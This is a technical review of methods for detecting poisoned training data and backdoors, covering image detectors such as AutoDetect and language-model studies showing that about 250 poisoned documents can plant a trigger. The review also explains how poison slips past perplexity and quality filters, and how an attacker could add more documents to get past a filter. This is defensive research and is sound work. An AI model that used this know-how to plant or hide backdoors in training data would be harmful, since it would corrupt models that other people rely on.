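Suppose an attacker stamps a 3×3 patch on a 32×32 greyscale image. The patch covers 9 of the 1,024 positions, or 0.9%. An autoencoder rebuilds clean images with an average error of 0.05 per pixel, and this average varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the autoencoder misses every pixel of the patch by 0.5, the average error for the whole image is

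(1,015 × 0.05 + 9 × 0.5) / 1,024 ≈ 0.054

That is less than half a standard deviation above normal. If the clean averages follow a bell curve, a cut-off low enough to catch half of the triggered images would also remove about 35% of the clean ones. Even an error of 1 on all nine pixels would raise the average only to 0.058.

The classification loss may not help detect backdoors, since a network can learn a trigger within its first few epochs. An autoencoder trained on the poisoned images could also learn the trigger, because it is a recurring pattern.

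Measuring smaller areas is more promising. Within the nine pixels of the patch, the average error is 0.5, ten times the normal level.

### Scoring an image by its worst region

*AutoDetect*, which researchers at the Dutch institute TNO published in September 2025, works this way. It looks for poisoned photographs in the training data of object detectors, which are models that find and name the objects in a picture. For a photograph of 320×320 pixels, it proceeds as follows:

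1. Rebuild the photograph with an autoencoder and record the error at each pixel.
2. Slide a 25×25 window over the photograph, one pixel at a time, and average the error inside it at each position.
3. Keep the highest of these averages.
4. Compare it with a bell curve fitted to the window errors of clean photographs, and flag the photograph if it falls in, say, the top 5%.

The last step probably did not work exactly as described. A photograph has 87,616 window positions, and about 5% of clean windows should lie above the cut-off, so most clean photographs should contain at least one such window. Yet the method was 95% accurate on a test set that was half clean, so it flagged at most a tenth of the clean photographs. The TNO researchers may have fitted the curve to each clean photograph's worst window instead.

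They trained the autoencoder on MS COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs that they assumed to be clean, and fitted the bell curve to clean photographs of the same kind as the suspect ones. For their own collection of military and civilian vehicles, 99 photographs were enough to fit the curve, and a person could check that many by hand. Training the autoencoder on photographs from the suspect dataset's own domain brought no improvement, so a defender can keep the suspect data out of the autoencoder's training and avoid most of the contamination problem.

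The table gives the area under the curve, for which guessing would score 0.5:

| Detector | MS COCO | VOC2007 (everyday photographs) | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| PAD | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.902 |
| PaDiM | 0.637 | 0.555 | 0.538 |
| TRACE | 0.924 | 0.939 | not tested |

PAD looks for regions that do not fit their surroundings and needs no clean data. PaDiM, a factory-inspection method, compares regions with those of normal images. TRACE examines how a trained model behaves. The figures for TRACE come from its own paper. Three other factory-inspection methods did no better than guessing on MS COCO. They suit products that all look alike, so varied street scenes and living rooms are hard for them.

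Half of the photographs in each test set were poisoned. Suppose a defender instead runs AutoDetect on 10,000 photographs, of which 100 are poisoned, and it correctly classifies 95% of the poisoned photographs and 95% of the clean ones. It would flag 95 poisoned photographs and 495 clean ones. That might still be acceptable, because the defender would lose only 5% of the clean photographs.

Smaller patches are a more serious problem. With the usual window, the area under the curve was 0.503 for a 10×10 patch, no better than guessing. Shrinking the window to match the patch raised it only to 0.632. Yet when the TNO researchers attacked one object detector with 30% poison, the 10×10 patch had the highest success rate of the nine sizes they tried, at 39.4%. That result doesn't support their doubt that such small patches can do much harm.

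Those attack results are hard to interpret because the poisoned models often put clean images in the attacker's class at about the same rate as patched ones. The wrong labels may therefore have done more damage than the patch. The researchers also did not remove the flagged photographs and retrain a model, so it is unknown how much protection AutoDetect gives.

### Judging one class at a time

Smutny (2025) tested a detector related to the critic in De-Pois. He trained a generative adversarial network for each handwritten digit on 1,000 unpoisoned images of that digit and kept only the discriminator. As with the critic, a low score marks an image as suspicious.

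For mislabelled images, the results depended on the digit. The discriminator for 0s clearly separated them from all other digits. The discriminator for 4s gave higher scores to 1s and 9s than to 4s, so it would accept a 9 labelled "4". CAE's classifier has an advantage here because it learns the classes together.

Smutny also altered correctly labelled digits by varying amounts. The discriminators caught all the altered images once the change per pixel reached about 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the digit, which is a large change if pixels run from 0 to 1. He set the cut-off at the average score of a separate group of clean images, so the discriminator presumably rejects about half of all clean images. With an uncalibrated cut-off of zero, the discriminators found hardly any poison below a change of 0.1, although his tests on a simple classifier suggest that even changes of 0.01 can do harm. Smutny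 recommends the method only as a first check alongside others.

### Rebuilding a network's internal activations

A trigger that covers 1% of an image can change how a network classifies it, so the network's activations, the numbers in its hidden layers, may show the trigger more clearly than the pixels do. In *Poisoning-Attack Detection Using an Auto-encoder for Deep Learning Models*, El Moadine, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2023) trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the activations in a classifier's second-to-last layer.

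They had a different purpose from Razmi and Xiong, though. In their scenario, a model's owner shares it with other users, who train it further on their own data and send it back. The autoencoder's reconstruction errors on some chosen inputs help the owner tell a poisoned model from one that honest users have improved. El Moadine and colleagues report that this worked on several network designs, including a model for finding cancer in mammograms.

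The method evaluates a whole model and does not identify the training examples that poisoned it. It also starts from a trusted model that the owner trained before anyone else could alter it, which a defender with a single suspect dataset does not have.

### When the encoder comes from someone else

Many developers download an encoder that someone else has trained on a large collection of images, leave its weights fixed, and train only a few final layers on their own data. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether poison detectors still work under these conditions.

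They used CIFAR-10 photographs, with poison making up 20% of the class that the attacker had chosen. The attacks were BadNets, with its visible trigger, and Blended, which mixes a pattern into the whole image. Each detector filtered the data, and then Zhang and colleagues trained the final layers on what was left:

| Detector | BadNets poison caught | BadNets success rate afterwards | Blended poison caught | Blended success rate afterwards |
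|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92% | – | 89% |
| Activation clustering | 72% | 76% | 0% | 82% |
| Spectral | 50% | 59% | 64% | 39% |
| SPECTRE | 22% | 75% | 29% | 69% |
| ASSET | 32% | 65% | 23% | 87% |

Spectral and SPECTRE also flagged about 37% of the clean images. ASSET did poorly even when given 1,000 clean examples. In tests by Qi and colleagues, SPECTRE had caught nearly all the poison from ordinary backdoor attacks, so the setting appears to matter a great deal.

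Ordinary backdoor poison stands out only if the network can adjust its representations to the trigger, which a fixed encoder can't do. It represents a frog image containing the trigger much like an ordinary frog image, unless the trigger happens to resemble something it learned before. The final layers can still learn to respond to the trigger, but Zhang and colleagues found that the boundary between clean and poisoned examples in their representations blurred or disappeared.

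The order of learning also changed with a clean encoder. The final layers learned BadNets poison about as fast as clean data, and Blended poison more slowly. CAE+ relies on poison being learned more slowly than clean data, but a defender would not know which of the two patterns to expect. In a test on traffic signs, the 1,960 examples with the lowest losses included no BadNets poison, so a defence that treats low losses as a sign of poison would have removed only clean data.

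The encoder may contain a backdoor. An attacker can publish an encoder that gives any image with a certain trigger nearly the same representation as a stop sign. A developer who downloads it and trains the final layers on clean data then gets a model that classifies every triggered image as a stop sign. Filtering the data can't prevent this, because the data contains no poison. If the attacker has also poisoned the developer's data with the same trigger, a detector that uses the downloaded encoder may fail to flag those images.

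CAE trains its own small encoder from scratch, so a compromised download would not affect its scores. But it examines only the training data and would not detect a compromised encoder in the target model.

Zhang and colleagues start with the images that look most trustworthy, which are those that belong to the largest group of their class in several layers of the network and keep the same neighbours from layer to layer. They then enlarge this selection, use it to decide which parts of the encoder to trust, and train the final model on a gradually growing set of examples. They report better results than 14 existing defences. Like Meta-Sift, the method assumes that clean examples outnumber poisoned ones in every class.

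### A few hundred documents among millions

Language models learn mostly from text that anyone can publish on the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that an attacker might need little poisoned data. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach models to produce gibberish after the trigger.

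The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data. The same pattern held in *fine-tuning*, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

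For the largest models, the 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words) each and made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion training tokens. If all documents were that long, fewer than two per million would be poisoned. *Activation clustering*, by contrast, was tried on a dataset that was 33% poison.

CAE's mixture model would almost certainly fail to find 250 poisoned documents among 155 million clean ones. It chooses the two curves that give the highest total when the log probability densities of all the scores are added up. With the curves from the earlier example, where clean scores centre on 0.10 and poisoned scores on 0.45, giving the poisoned documents their own curve would add about 59 to the total for each document, or roughly 15,000 altogether. But using the second curve to fit the clean scores better by only 0.0001 per document would add just as much. Real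 scores are never perfectly bell-shaped, so the second curve would fit some ordinary variation among clean documents instead.

A defender could instead discard the 1% of documents with the highest scores. That would remove about 1.5 million documents, nearly all of them clean, and the F1 score would be close to zero. The loss might still be worth it if the 1% included most of the poison. The attacker could respond by publishing more poisoned documents. They would need 2,500 to get 250 past a filter that catches 90% of the poison, and 25,000 if the filter catches 99%.

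The result is a limited guide to real attacks. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages, and their pretraining attacks did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studied backdoors meant to survive that later training. When poison made up 0.01% or less of the training data, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after all the later stages, although each setting had only one training run.

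### Does poisoned text look unusual?

The closest equivalent of reconstruction error for text is *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts the tokens. It is the exponential of the average loss per token. The gibberish in the 250 documents would probably be easy to catch with perplexity, because no model can predict random tokens. Souly and colleagues were not trying to hide the gibberish. A fluent document with a short trigger would be harder to catch, for the same reason as the nine pixels in the image.

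*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on poisoned versions of three text datasets:

| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poison | Area under the curve | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.8% |
| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% |
| FalseReject | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% |

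The filter could flag up to 5% of the clean examples, so flagging at random would have caught about 5% of the poison. The poison read more smoothly than the clean text, especially when the clean text was real tweets. A filter that removed the *smoothest* text would have done well on the last two datasets, but a defender would have to know in advance to filter that way. Filtering by high loss also caught little of the poison.

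Detectors built to find unusual text did not do much better in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026). The attacker wants a model to reveal questions that other users contributed to its training data. Each poisoned example pairs an ordinary request, such as one for a question about matrices, with a sensible question in response. Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 of these examples with 5,040 clean ones and ran three anomaly detectors on the requests, the responses, or both.

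The detectors found no poison in five of the nine settings. In the best result, they caught 39% of the poison, with an F1 of 0.378. The cut-off matched the true share of poison, about 2%, which a real defender would not know. A language model that judged the quality of each example had an F1 of only 0.024.

The filters that developers already use to clean web text rarely help either, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026). Published collections of poison passed these filters about as often as matching clean text did, with differences of at most 6.4 percentage points. One classifier, which scores the quality of web pages, had learned to recognise good writing. Because poison can be well written, the classifier would have kept 42.6% of the text from a poisoned source called Poison Fountain, but only 11.2% of real English pages.

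Some detectors for other kinds of data have done well. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) ranks examples for a text-summarising model by an estimate of how much each one influences it, then checks the behaviour of the highest-ranked 20%. In one attack with 10% poison, that 20% contained 86% of the poison. The tests covered contamination of 5% to 20%, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work at two documents in a million. For datasets that pair images with text, *TraceGuard* (2026) caught 98% of the poison on average and removed 5% of the clean data, while the best earlier filter caught 47% and removed 23%.

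As of October 2026, nobody appears to have tested CAE, CAE+ or a similar combination of reconstruction error and classification loss on poisoned text. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) applies autoencoders to the activations of language models, but to explain how backdoor defences differ. In fine-tuning data, a detector could treat the response as the label and check how well it fits the request. Web text for pretraining has no separate label, and a model learns from it by predicting the next token. CAE's two scores would therefore largely reduce to one, the loss that a perplexity filter already measures.
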